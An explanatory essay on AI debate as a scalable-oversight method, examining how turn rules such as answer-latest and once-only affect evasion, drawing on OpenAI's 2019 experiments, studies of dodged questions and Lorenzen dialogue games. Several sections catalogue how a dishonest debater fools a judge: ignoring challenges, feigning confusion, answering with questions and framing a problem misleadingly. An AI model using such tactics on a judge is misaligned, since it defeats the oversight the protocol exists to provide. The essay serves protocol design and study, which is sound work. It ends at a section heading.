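# How turn rules affect evasion in AI debate

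## What is AI debate, and what do its turn rules decide?

AI debate is a method for checking the work of AI systems that may know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who is either a person or a weaker AI model. The judge reads their arguments and decides who won. Developers can then reward the winner during training, or use the verdict to check an answer they already have. Every debate follows a protocol, a set of rules about who may speak, when, and in reply to what. The protocol affects how easily a debater defending a false claim can avoid answering an awkward question.

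The method responds to a problem in how developers train AI systems. Roughly, they let a system attempt a task, score the attempt, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A program can score some tasks, such as writing code that has to pass tests, but others need a person's judgement, and the person may reward work that only looks good. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates they ran between people at OpenAI in 2019, compares this to paying a physicist by how good the answers look to a layperson. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics about subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one, and even an expert would find the finished work very hard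 to judge directly. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the predominant protocol in research on this problem.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater trained to win should learn to be honest. Irving and his co-authors treat this claim as empirical, so it could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

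Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument down to a point the judge can settle, without covering everything one could say about beaches and temperatures. Because both debaters are strong and want to win, the judge can learn something from that one line about all the lines they left out. If Alice had said "Wait, no... Hawaii!" instead of raising the passport, Irving and colleagues say Bob should win, because a debater who switches arguments admits defeat.

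The steps of the game don't enforce this, however. Alice is free to say "Hawaii", and she loses only if the judge notices that she has dropped Alaska and holds it against her. Debaters may also leave some arguments unanswered. A speaker in competitive debating loses marks for failing to answer every argument from the other side, but a debater in the 2018 game can find a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments and ignore the rest, since otherwise the debate could not stay short. So the judge has to distinguish an attacker who sensibly ignores most of the opponent's arguments from a defender who ignores the one that matters.

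The paper's only formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits instead of language. An honest debater and a liar both saw the picture and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small image classifier that could see nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, but 74.4% when the liar could leave the false digit open and win on any wrong guess. The rule against changing one's story therefore had a large effect, with the same judge and the same method of choosing moves on both sides. But neither debater had to answer questions, so the experiment is weak evidence about evasion in words.

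In the 2018 proposal, both debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experiments usually assign one side the truth and the other a falsehood, so that a win for the honest side shows that honesty is an advantage. "Debate" can also refer more loosely to methods in which several AI models discuss a question and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. The distinction matters for evasion because a dodge before a judge works only if the judge doesn't penalize it.

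### A dispute about prime numbers

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their rules with a dispute over how many primes there are up to 20. Alice claims there are 9, because there are 5 up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. Bob correctly says there are 8. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, four in each half of the range. Alice's only error is her count for the lower half, since her addition and her count for the upper half are both correct.

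Bob therefore wants to ask Alice to name her five primes up to 10. She has no good answer, because any list of five must contain a number that isn't prime, such as 9. Even a judge who could never count the primes in a long range can see that 9 is 3 times 3. Alice would rather discuss the upper half, where she can truthfully list 11, 13, 17 and 19 and invite the judge to test each one. She could also explain at length why 5 and 4 make 9, or quibble about where "up to 10" stops.

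With only 20 numbers, the judge could do the count without help. Irving and colleagues have much larger counts in mind. In those, the opponent names the half that contains the error, then the half of that half that contains it, and so on until the debaters disagree about a single number. The method works only if Bob can move the debate to the lower half and keep it there.

A *challenge* is a move that disputes a claim or demands support for it, like Bob's request for the five primes. It remains an *open challenge* until Alice answers it or concedes. Even a bad answer closes it. If Alice offers 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, Bob has to make a new challenge to the 9. *Concession* means accepting the opponent's claim or objection, which settles it for the rest of the debate. Once Alice grants that there are only four primes up to 10, she can't go back to claiming there are five.

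*Evasion* is any move that uses a turn without answering or conceding the challenge. Alice evades if she replies to Bob's request by asking what he means by "name". A *topic switch* is an evasion that moves the debate to another claim, as when she replies with her list of primes from 11 to 20.

Neither term implies bad faith. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005), a formal study of rules for arguing, gives an example in which Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga replies that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul objects that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga then says the car is unsafe anyway because its top speed is very high, without defending the newspapers. By the definition above, she has switched topic and left a challenge unanswered. Yet if her point about speed holds up, it may no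 longer matter whether the newspapers were right. A protocol that blocked every evasion would block Olga's reply as well as Alice's.

### What a turn rule fixes

Turn rules can set who speaks when, how many moves a turn contains, and how long a reply may be. They can also set which earlier moves a debater may answer and how often, when the debate ends, and what silence counts as.

In the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), the speaking order can be random, set in advance, or chosen by a coordinator as the debate goes on, or the debaters can make their statements simultaneously. The experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses simultaneous statements. Each debater writes three times and sees only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. Alice can't answer a challenge from Bob until the next round, because she writes her statement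 while he writes his. If he first asks for the five primes in the third round, she never gets a turn to answer, and the judge can't fairly treat her silence as evasion.

If a turn allows only one move, Alice must choose between answering Bob and talking about the upper half. If it allows several, she can do both and hope the judge remembers the part that went well. Bob also benefits from having several moves, because he can raise several challenges at once and leave Alice to deal with them all. A tight length limit leaves little room for padding, but it also gives a debater a plausible excuse for not answering the question. The simultaneous debates just described allow 100 words a turn, and Barnes and colleagues allowed 250 characters for a claim together with its supporting claims.

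Debates need a stopping rule because a stubborn debater can always find more to say. Prakken notes that a "filibustering" player can always challenge the premises of each new argument, and that a player who never gives in may avoid losing until the other gets tired. Many experiments therefore fix the length, at three turns each in the case above and at five in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. A fixed length prevents endless debate, but it lets Alice fill her turns with true but irrelevant remarks until the debate ends.

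How much Alice gains by evading a question depends on how the protocol treats silence, and protocols differ a good deal on this. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, reviews a system that Jim Mackenzie published in 1979, in which silence implies consent. A claim binds the listener as well as the speaker until the listener challenges it. If Bob states that there are four primes up to 10 and Alice talks about something else, she has accepted his claim. Prakken's own system of 2005 puts the burden on whoever faces an unanswered attack. If Bob asks Alice to support a claim, she is losing until she gives a reason, and then it is up to Bob to attack that reason. The record of moves therefore shows who is ahead. Mackenzie's system tracks what each player is committed to but does not define who wins.

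Irving and colleagues get a similar effect in a game where the judge has to decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog without seeing it. Each debater may reveal one pixel in the whole debate. Alice can state the colour of a pixel without revealing it, and if she is lying, Bob can win at once by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she told the truth. This works because Bob has an easy reply that is certain to settle the matter. Ordinary arguments in words rarely allow such a reply, so the judge has to decide what a silence means.

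### Answering the latest challenge, or going back to an old one

The strictest rules about which moves a debater may answer come from logic. In Paul Lorenzen's dialogue games, one player defends a logical formula against another player's attacks. Alama (2013), in *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games*, lists two of the standard restrictions: a player may respond only to the most recent open attack, and may answer each attack at most once. Applied to challenges in a debate, these restrictions make up the *answer-latest rule*. Suppose Bob challenges Alice's lower half and then, before she has replied, her upper half. Under this rule she must defend the upper half first, which suits her well, and she gets only one answer to each challenge.

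The rule forbids *re-defence*, which means returning to an earlier challenge, even one already answered, and giving a new answer. For example, Alice lists 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, Bob shows that 9 is divisible by 3, and Alice goes back to his original request and offers 1 in place of 9. Prakken calls this backtracking. His protocols allow it only if the new reply differs from the old one, and do not let a player use it to take back a concession.

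The answer-latest rule has two parts, latest-first and once-only, and a protocol can have one without the other. Under once-only alone, Alice can give only one list of five primes, but she can put off giving it, perhaps until the debate is over. Under latest-first alone, she has to deal with Bob's request as soon as he makes it, but when 9 fails she can try 1, and Bob has to use a turn on each attempt. This assumes latest-first is purely a rule about order. In Alama's wording, an answered attack is no longer open, so his version of latest-first already excludes a second answer. A system by the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe falls in between. As Prakken describes it, a player may give several alternative replies within one turn, but may not postpone a reply or come back later to change it.

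The once-only rule also applies to the honest debater. If Alice asks Bob to list his eight primes and he forgets the 2, he can't try again.

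## How do debaters avoid a challenge when turns are free?

OpenAI's 2019 debate experiments began with hardly any turn rules. Two debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters (three or four sentences) at a time. Neither had to reply to anything the other wrote. One stayed honest and defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. Beth Barnes, who worked on the experiments, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that the debaters were pretending to be AI models and trying to win. The team observed the debates, then changed the rules to favour honesty.

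Barnes and colleagues tried several kinds of question and settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need a careful grasp of physics but little calculation. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters understood the physics much better than the judges, which represented the gap between a strong AI system and the person checking it.

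The first judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy after a debate, with no help, and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could also talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even with very able and motivated judges who spent about an hour, so careless judging can't be the whole explanation.

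After this the team stopped looking for small statistical advantages and set a stricter target. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, and take at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team came to believe its existing procedure would never meet this target. Barnes and colleagues give no error rates for the free-text debates, so the evidence is their own impression of debates they ran and sometimes took part in. They had wanted the method to work, which makes their account of its failure easier to believe, but it doesn't show how often evasion decided the result.

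### The evasions the team saw

In theory, the honest debater wins by pointing out the flaw in the other side's argument and keeping the judge's attention on it, but in practice the dishonest debater could often avoid the challenge.

The crudest method was to ignore the question. A debater with no good answer continued with their own case, and the honest debater had to use part of the next 350 characters to ask again. Each repeated request left less room to explain the physics to the judge.

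Other debaters pretended not to understand the question, or complained that it was too vague to answer. This evasion is harder to punish, because honest debaters sometimes need clarification too. Debaters can also find plenty of excuses in physics questions, since a word like "displacement" can mean several things. They exploited the same ambiguity to reinterpret their own earlier claims.

A debater could also reply with a new question. Barnes and colleagues print an exchange about a melting iceberg in which the dishonest debater did this while feigning confusion. The honest debater had just secured agreement on one point, and then asked whether the water level would still be the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place.

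The answer is yes. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface, however its density was spread. A berg with an air bubble in it is an extreme case of uneven density, so answering "yes" would have nearly settled a puzzle about bubbles, and answering "no" would have been a plain mistake that the honest debater could attack.

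The dishonest debater said neither and instead began the reply by asking, "What do you mean by the density varying?" This gave the turn back and made the question look unclear, although the honest debater had just explained what was varying and why.

In the next sentence, the debater asked whether the berg's overall density, its total mass divided by its total volume, was supposed to stay constant. As long as the berg floats, the water level stays the same whether or not the overall density changes, so a debater who knew the physics could have answered at once for both cases. But the question sounds like an expert being careful, and it makes the opening question look sincere. A judge can test a request for clarification by asking whether the answer would differ between the two readings, though only a judge who knows the physics can apply this test.

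The dishonest debater then asked the honest debater to explain why their answer was the same for two cases, A and W, even though the densities were different. (The letters presumably stand for bergs containing air and water.) The question was fair and had a good answer, which is that both bergs float. But it was also a new challenge, and it shifted attention to whether the honest debater was being consistent. Each side now had a question to answer. If the honest debater answered only the new one, the old one would be forgotten, and if they insisted on the old one, they would seem to be dodging too. Barnes and colleagues comment that the dishonest debater was playing for time and trying to take control of the flow of the debate. The whole reply was about 240 characters long, so the dishonest debater still had room to say yes or no.

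Many debates never reached this level of skill and looked more like two people restating the most persuasive part of their case in slightly different words. In the dispute about primes, Alice would be doing this if she repeated her list for the upper half every time Bob asked about the lower half. A reader commenting on the work of Barnes and colleagues expected that a debater caught on a particular point would also start arguing that the point is irrelevant, as it sometimes is.

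The last problem on the team's list, and the hardest to see, is that a dishonest debater could divide a question in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that division. Suppose a debater splits the iceberg puzzle into the ice below the waterline, which shrinks as it melts and lowers the level, and the ice above it, which adds water and raises the level. Both claims are true. The debater can then talk about how high a berg with a bubble floats, and leave the judge thinking that the raising effect must be larger. The two effects cancel exactly, but nobody working within this division has a reason to compare the weight of the berg with the weight of the water it displaces.

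The debater can answer every question the opponent asks, so this isn't strictly evasion, but the useful question may never come up. The team noticed that debates went worse when the honest debater could only attack a compelling dishonest case than when they had a case of their own. The team therefore wanted both sides to make a constructive argument and to write simultaneously, and later tried formats that limited each round to one disputed claim.

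A debater who has no answer could also concede, but experiments often rule this out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instructs each debater to counter the opponent's critiques, without specifying which ones or when, and forbids conceding or abandoning the assigned statement before the debate ends. If the statement is false and the opponent finds a decisive objection, the debater can only answer badly or evade. The dishonest debaters at OpenAI were in much the same position because they had to defend the worse answer.

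### Why a judge lets a question drop

Barnes and colleagues found that judges in the free-text format struggled to keep track of which objections and questions a debater had dealt with. Each message might raise a question, answer an earlier one, half answer it, or do several of these things at once, and the transcript didn't mark which.

People can lose track of even a single question. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) describes four experiments that tested whether listeners notice when a speaker answers a different question from the one asked. In the first, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate online. The moderator asked the second speaker about health care in some versions and illegal drug use in others, but he always gave the same answer, about universal health care. Afterwards, viewers tried to pick the topic he had been asked about from a list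 of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Among viewers given no special instructions, 88% remembered the question when the speaker answered it, but 39% did when he dodged it. Many of the others thought the moderator had asked about health care, which was the topic of the speaker's answer. Only 25% of viewers told to think about whether they liked the speakers recalled the dodged question, compared with 69% of those told to watch for whether the speakers answered.

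The dodge was not especially subtle. When a separate group of 48 people read the answer by itself, 94% matched it to health care. But listeners tended to forget the question. A second experiment, with 243 people listening to an audio version, added a much cruder dodge, in which the speaker gave the health care answer to a question about the War on Terror. After this dodge, 70% remembered the question, compared with 54% after the dodge of the drugs question and 82% after a proper answer. Listeners also rated him lower for qualities such as honesty and likeability, at 2.75 out of 6, compared with 3.28 after the drugs question and 3.46 after a proper answer. A debater is therefore more likely to switch topic unnoticed by moving to a neighbouring claim, as Alice does when she goes from the lower half of the range to the upper half.

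In Rogers and Norton's third experiment, the speaker answered the right question badly, using the same words as before but adding pauses and "um"s. The 275 viewers rated him 2.78 for this and 3.24 when he fluently answered the wrong question. An honest debater who struggles to explain a hard point in a few hundred characters may be at a similar disadvantage against an opponent who changes the subject smoothly.

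In the last experiment, with 288 viewers, recall of the dodged question rose from 39% to 88% when the question stayed on the screen during the answer. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" might help the dodger, because the evasive answer would seem to fit it.

A debate judge with a written transcript has several advantages over these viewers, who heard each speech once, could not look back, and had no opponent to point out the dodge. The viewers were also recalling a question, not deciding who was right. The effect also varied in size, since 67% recalled the dodged question in the third experiment even without a caption. But the viewers had only two questions to remember, and the OpenAI judges lost track even though they had the text in front of them and were trying hard.

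### Do language models go round in circles?

The OpenAI debaters were people, and language models may behave differently. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) measured how much models repeat themselves in debates. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) debated 71 motions from a university debating championship in six languages. Each debate had eight turns of four or five sentences.

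Another model broke each turn into separate claims. Software then converted each claim into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with every earlier claim by either side in the same debate. A claim's score was its similarity to the closest earlier one, with 1 for an identical meaning. English debates averaged 0.66 and Chinese debates 0.71. In one English debate, the claims that the quality of art "can be assessed objectively" and that it "can be evaluated objectively" appeared two turns apart and had a similarity of 0.997.

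A high score isn't enough to show that a debater was stalling. When people judged 200 pairs of claims for repetition, their ratings correlated with the score at only 0.195, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Lai also had a model sort 200 pairs from the most similar tenth by how the later claim related to the earlier one, and it classed 28.5% as redundant restatement, 35% as rebuttal and 36.5% as refinement. A direct answer can score as high as a repeated slogan because someone who answers an objection has to mention what the objection was about.

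The score errs in the opposite direction when a debater switches topic. If Alice drops the lower half and brings up something no one has mentioned, her claim is unlike anything earlier in the debate and scores as new. Lai tested an instruction to introduce at least one new argument, example or consideration each turn, and similarity fell in all six languages. A separate model marked the English and Chinese debates out of ten, and its marks for developing the arguments rose in both languages. Its marks for engaging with the other side and its unresolved points rose by 0.70 in English but by only 0.10 in Chinese, too little to distinguish from chance. Debaters who add new material therefore don't necessarily answer challenges.

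Models can also drift off topic when they have nothing to gain by it. *Stay Focused* (2025) examines discussions in which several models work together on a problem, with no judge to persuade. Depending on the task, 7% to 89% of the discussions drifted away from the problem and produced worse results, though some later recovered. So a model that changes the subject in a debate may be dodging a question it can't answer, or it may just have drifted.

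### Measuring whether a reply is an answer

Detecting evasion directly requires comparing each reply with the question before it. The largest recent effort uses interviews with US presidents. In *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in which 124 teams registered to build systems that classify such replies. The systems had to label each reply as clear, ambivalent or a clear non-reply, and then assign it to one of nine types, which include explicit answers, dodging, deflection, generalities and half-answers.

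*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes one of the competing systems, counts requests for clarification as clear non-replies, along with refusals and claims of ignorance. The opening of the iceberg reply would belong in this category. So would a sincere request, since the label describes what the reply did, regardless of motive. Presidents rarely ask for clarification. Another team's paper, *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), puts clarification at 3% of the replies, dodging at 21% and explicit answers at 31%.

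The best system scored 0.89 out of 1 at classifying the clarity of replies, on a measure that weights rare and common categories equally. The best score for identifying the type of evasion was 0.68. People also find the fine distinctions hard. Thomas and colleagues found that agreement between annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.97 when separating clear replies from clear non-replies, but 0.71 when separating clear replies from ambivalent ones. Flat refusals are easy to spot, but any rule that requires an answer will be hard to apply to replies that address only part of the question, or something close to it.

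Courtroom cross-examination is closer to debate, because the questioner and the witness want opposite verdicts. For *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) had annotators label about 800 turns from three well-known US trials by how each reply affected the witness's side. A reply could help, harm, do neither, or commit the witness to nothing. Some witnesses avoided committing themselves. In the trial of Enron executives, for example, a defence lawyer asked the company's former finance chief, Andrew Fastow, whether he was suggesting that other senior managers had committed fraud to raise the share price. Fastow replied, "Are you asking me?" In another trial, a lawyer asked an expert witness which coercive tactics he thought the police had used, and the witness said he first needed to break the interrogation down into parts.

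Language models were poor at this labelling. Their average agreement with the human annotators was 0.14, compared with 0.59 among the annotators themselves. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer ones may do better.

The scoring system that Zheng and colleagues built on these labels also suggests why a witness would choose to evade. A witness loses one point for a harmful admission and half a point for a reply that commits to nothing. The researchers accept that the exact values are somewhat arbitrary, but the order is plausible. A witness whose only true answer is damaging therefore does better by not giving it. The scores cover only the immediate effect of each reply, so the witness gains more than half a point by evading if the questioner never returns to the question.

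## What changes when a debater must answer the latest challenge?

The answer-latest rule looks like a simple remedy for ignored questions, and logicians have studied its effects for decades. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*, Paul Lorenzen proposed explaining logic through arguments between two players in 1958. He and Kuno Lorenz developed the idea into games with exact rules. The games have no judge, and a player wins by leaving the other without a legal move. They are therefore a poor model of persuasion, but they let logicians prove which claims a player can defend under each set of turn rules.

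Alice, the proponent, states a claim and defends it, and Bob, the opponent, challenges it. Their claims combine basic statements, such as "it is raining", with logical words such as "and" and "not". Neither player can challenge a basic statement. For any other statement, the main logical word determines how to challenge it and how to answer the challenge.

| Statement | Challenge | Answer |
|---|---|---|
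| A and B | Ask for A or ask for B (the challenger chooses) | State the part requested |
| A or B | Ask which | State A or state B (the defender chooses) |
| If A, then B | State A | State B |
| Not A | State A | None |
| Everything is F | Name a thing | State that this thing is F |
| Something is F | Ask which thing | Name a thing and state that it is F |

Some challenges are claims. If Alice says "if it rains, the match is off", Bob challenges her by claiming that it is raining, and she answers by claiming that the match is off. If she instead says "it is not raining", he challenges her by claiming that it is. She has no direct answer, so she must make another move, perhaps using his claim.

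Further rules control the order of play. In the strict version:

- Alice states her claim, and then the players take turns. Each move must challenge or answer something the other player said.
- Alice may make a basic statement only if Bob has already made it.
- If several challenges are open, a player may answer only the most recent one.
- A player may answer each challenge only once.
- Bob may challenge each of Alice's statements only once, but Alice may challenge Bob's repeatedly.

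The third rule, latest-first, and the fourth, once-only, bind both players. The rule on basic statements binds only Alice, and prevents her from winning by introducing her own facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) explains that she can support her claim only with basic statements that Bob has made, so he can't reasonably dispute them.

A single win doesn't prove much, because it may depend on which challenge the opponent chose. Suppose Alice claims "A, and if A then A". If Bob asks for the second part, he has to state A to challenge it, and Alice wins by repeating A. If he asks for the first part, she loses, because she can't state A before he does. Logicians therefore call a claim valid only if Alice has a winning strategy, meaning a way to win whatever Bob does.

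### Playing "A or not A"

Alice now claims "A or not A", where A is a basic statement. Bob asks which of the two she is claiming. She can't choose A because he hasn't stated it, so she chooses "not A", and he challenges this by stating A. Alice then has no move left, because she can't answer a challenge to "not A", can't challenge a basic statement, and has already answered Bob's earlier question. Neither player had a choice at any point, so Alice always loses this debate.

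In the looser version in the Internet Encyclopedia, Bob must still answer the latest challenge first and answer each challenge only once, but Alice doesn't have to follow either rule. The game is the same until Bob states A. Alice then answers his first question again, this time with A, which he has just granted. Bob has no move left, so Alice wins.

A well-known mathematical argument works the same way as this apparent trick. Alice claims that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can give a rational number, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Bob asks for an example. Alice takes √2 to the power √2, which she says is irrational, and raises it to the power √2, which gives 2. Bob objects that √2 to the power √2 is rational. Alice replies that √2 to the power √2 is then already an example, because √2 is irrational.

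Her claim is true whether or not Bob's objection is correct. She changed her answer by using what he had said. In fact √2 to the power √2 is irrational, so her first example was right and Bob was wrong. Nobody could have learned that from their exchange, because it shows that an example exists without showing which one works.

### Two turn rules, two logics

In classical logic, every statement is either true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which, so "A or not A" always holds. Intuitionistic logic is based on proof instead. To prove "A or B", someone must prove A or prove B, and to prove "not A", they must show that A leads to a contradiction. If A is an unsolved problem, people may be unable to prove either A or "not A", so "A or not A" is not a general law of intuitionistic logic, which has only some of the laws of classical logic.

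Under the strict rules, Alice has a winning strategy for exactly the claims that are valid in intuitionistic logic. If she may also answer earlier challenges, and answer them more than once, she has a winning strategy for exactly the claims that are valid in classical logic. Both games use the same table of challenges and answers. Lorenz asserted the result for intuitionistic logic in the 1960s, but Uckelman, Alama and Knoks (2015), in *A curious dialogical logic and its composition problem*, note that his proof had gaps. Walter Felscher published the first complete proof in 1985.

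An onlooker can also learn more from a win in intuitionistic logic than from one in classical logic. As Uckelman and her co-authors point out, if "A or B" is valid in intuitionistic logic, then A is valid or B is valid, but in classical logic "A or B" can be valid when neither is. If Alice can always win "A or B" under the strict rules, the alternative she picks must be valid by itself. If she needs re-defence to win, an onlooker learns that "A or B" is valid but may not learn which alternative is true.

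In this game, Alice has no winning strategy for a claim that classical logic rejects, however often she uses re-defence to change her answer.

### Changing one rule at a time

The two rules block different claims. Once-only blocks "A or not A", since Alice needs to answer the same question twice. To see the effect of latest-first, suppose she claims "if not not A, then A". Bob challenges this by stating "not not A". Alice can't answer with A yet, so she challenges his statement by saying "not A", and he challenges that by stating A.

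Alice now wants to answer Bob's first challenge with A. Once-only allows this because she hasn't answered that challenge before. But Bob's challenge to "not A" is more recent, and it will stay open because a challenge to a negation has no answer. Latest-first therefore prevents her from ever answering the first challenge. In an AI debate, a badly framed question could also stop a debater from answering earlier questions if the debater had no way to reject it.

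Logicians have also tested the rules separately, with each rule binding both players or neither. Some of these tests add a rule that Bob must always respond to Alice's latest move.

| Latest-first | Once-only | Must Bob respond to Alice's latest move? | Claims Alice can always win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Makes no difference | Those valid in intuitionistic logic |
| Yes | No | Makes no difference | Those valid in intuitionistic logic |
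| No | Yes | Yes or no | A set that breaks a basic law of inference |
| No | No | Yes | Those valid in classical logic |
| No | No | No | Those valid in an odd logic called N |

Dropping the once-only rule by itself changes nothing, because Uckelman and Alama's version of the latest-first rule already prevents a debater from answering the same challenge twice. They explain this in the research blog that ends with *Farewell to dialogues* (2011).

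Dropping only the latest-first rule can leave Alice able to defend a premise and the step from it to a conclusion, but not the conclusion. She can always win "if not not A, then A", and she can always win the claim that this implies "A or not A", but she can't win "A or not A" itself. Uckelman had suspected that this set of rules might give intuitionistic logic, and wrote that the result surprised her. A similar fault would be serious in an AI debate if the judge combined verdicts from several rounds, because two sound verdicts could lead to a claim that no debater could defend.

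*A curious dialogical logic and its composition problem* (Alama and Uckelman, 2010) first described the logic N, which is odder still. N accepts "A or not A" but rejects "if A and B, then A", which looks impossible to doubt. It does so because Bob can now repeat himself. When Alice claims "if A and B, then A", he states "A and B", she asks for A, he states A, and she answers his challenge with A. His only move left is to answer her request for A again, which no rule prevents. He does this after each of her moves, so the game never ends and Alice never wins.

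"A or not A" avoids this problem because Alice wins it without challenging Bob, so he has no answer to repeat. Uckelman and colleagues don't dispute a reviewer's description of N as a rather silly logic, but they argue that its rules look as reasonable as the ones that give classical logic. Limiting how often Bob can repeat himself is enough to restore classical logic. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lets both players return to earlier challenges, but each must choose at the start how many times they may repeat a challenge or an answer.

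The once-only rule also has a loophole. Suppose Alice claims "not not (A or not A)" under the strict rules. Bob challenges this by stating "not (A or not A)", and Alice challenges him by stating "A or not A". Bob asks which one holds, she says "not A", and he states A. She can't answer his question again, but she can challenge his "not (A or not A)" a second time by restating "A or not A". This counts as a new statement, so Bob has to ask again which one holds. His question counts as a new challenge, so she can answer it with A, and she wins.

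Uckelman and Alama conjectured that the proponent never needs to repeat a move under the strict rules, but then found this case. An evasive debater could use the loophole. If Alice restates her claim in slightly different words and gets Bob to repeat his question, she can answer a second time without breaking the once-only rule. To prevent this, someone would have to decide when two questions are the same.

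### Do the strict rules force an answer?

The answer-latest rule determines which challenge a player may answer, but it doesn't force an answer, because the player can make a new challenge instead. The dishonest debater in OpenAI's iceberg exchange did something similar by responding to a question with questions.

In the formal games, Alice has to answer only when she has no other legal move, and she may never reach that point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which she claims that "if not everything is non-F, then something is F". Bob challenges this by granting the first half, and Alice challenges that in turn by stating that everything is non-F. Bob names a thing, Alice says it isn't F, and Bob says it is. The latest-first rule now prevents her from answering his original challenge, but she can repeat her own challenge indefinitely, so she neither wins nor loses.

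Endless repetition is also a practical problem. *Dialogues for proof search* (Alama, 2014) describes a computer program that tests claims by searching for a winning strategy under strict rules. It handled 8 of 22 test problems that used only "and", "or", "not" and "if". All 14 failures involved invalid claims, and a major obstacle was players' ability to keep repeating moves. When Alama banned repeated moves, the program could handle 19 of the 22. But the ban also prevents Alice from winning "not not (A or not A)", because she has to repeat a challenge to win it.

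Alama also tried making the proponent answer whenever an answer was legal. This is closer to what people might want from a rule against evasion, and it helped with the simple test problems. But it prevented the proponent from winning some valid claims that involved "everything" or "something".

A rule that requires debaters to answer the latest challenge immediately would block some honest questions as well as evasive ones. For example, Alice makes the trivially true claim that if someone has both the key and the alarm code, then someone has both. Bob challenges her by stating that someone has both, she answers that someone does, and he asks who. Her best move is to ask Bob whom he had in mind and then give the same name. If she has to answer at once, she must guess a name, and Bob can then name somebody else. She loses because the rule didn't let her ask first.

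### What re-defence means for AI debate

The formal results show that re-defence isn't dishonest in itself. A player may need it to win a valid claim, as Alice does with "A or not A", and in the game it never gives her a winning strategy for an invalid one. But it frees her from having to stand by her first answer. Uckelman and Alama describe the difference between the two logics as the proponent's ability to "change his mind" about a defence. This matters most when a judge has to decide which of several answers is correct, as is usually the case when developers use a debate to check an AI system's work. A debater who says "not A" and then "A" may have proved that one of them is right without showing which.

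The theorem is about formal logic, however, and applies to debates in ordinary language only by analogy. It concerns what players could achieve with perfect play, whereas a judge sees one debate between players who make mistakes. For example, the claim "not A, or if A then A" counts as valid because Alice can win under the strict rules by choosing the second part. But if she chooses "not A", she loses and can't go back, and a judge who saw only that game might wrongly decide that the claim was false.

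The players' roles also differ in most AI debates, where each debater defends one answer and attacks the other, and so is both proponent and opponent. The looser rules that give classical logic let Alice go back but not Bob. If both debaters can go back without limit, the debate may never end, as in the game for N.

Some logicians doubt that the games have much to do with real argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objection that they deal only with logical words and ignore the content of what people say. Uckelman and Alama argued against treating them as models of actual argument, partly because N shows how sensible rules can combine badly. *Inferentialist Game Semantics* (Waddington, Gheorghiu and Pym, 2026) describes a game for intuitionistic logic that keeps the once-only rule but is even less like debate. Each question gets at most one answer, and Alice can answer the main question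 only after the players have answered all the others. The opponent has no aims of its own, and the paper compares the game to solitaire rather than chess.

The most important difference for evasion is that in Lorenzen's game, Alice can make a basic statement only if Bob has already made it. In the dispute about primes, she went back to her list and offered 1 in place of 9. She couldn't do this in Lorenzen's game, because Bob never said that 1 is prime. In an ordinary-language debate she can say whatever she likes, and Bob has to use another turn to refute it. A debate rule closer to Lorenzen's would allow a new answer only if it relied on something the opponent had since granted. It would allow Alice's second example about √2, but not her switch from 9 to 1.

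## When does returning to an earlier challenge serve the truth?

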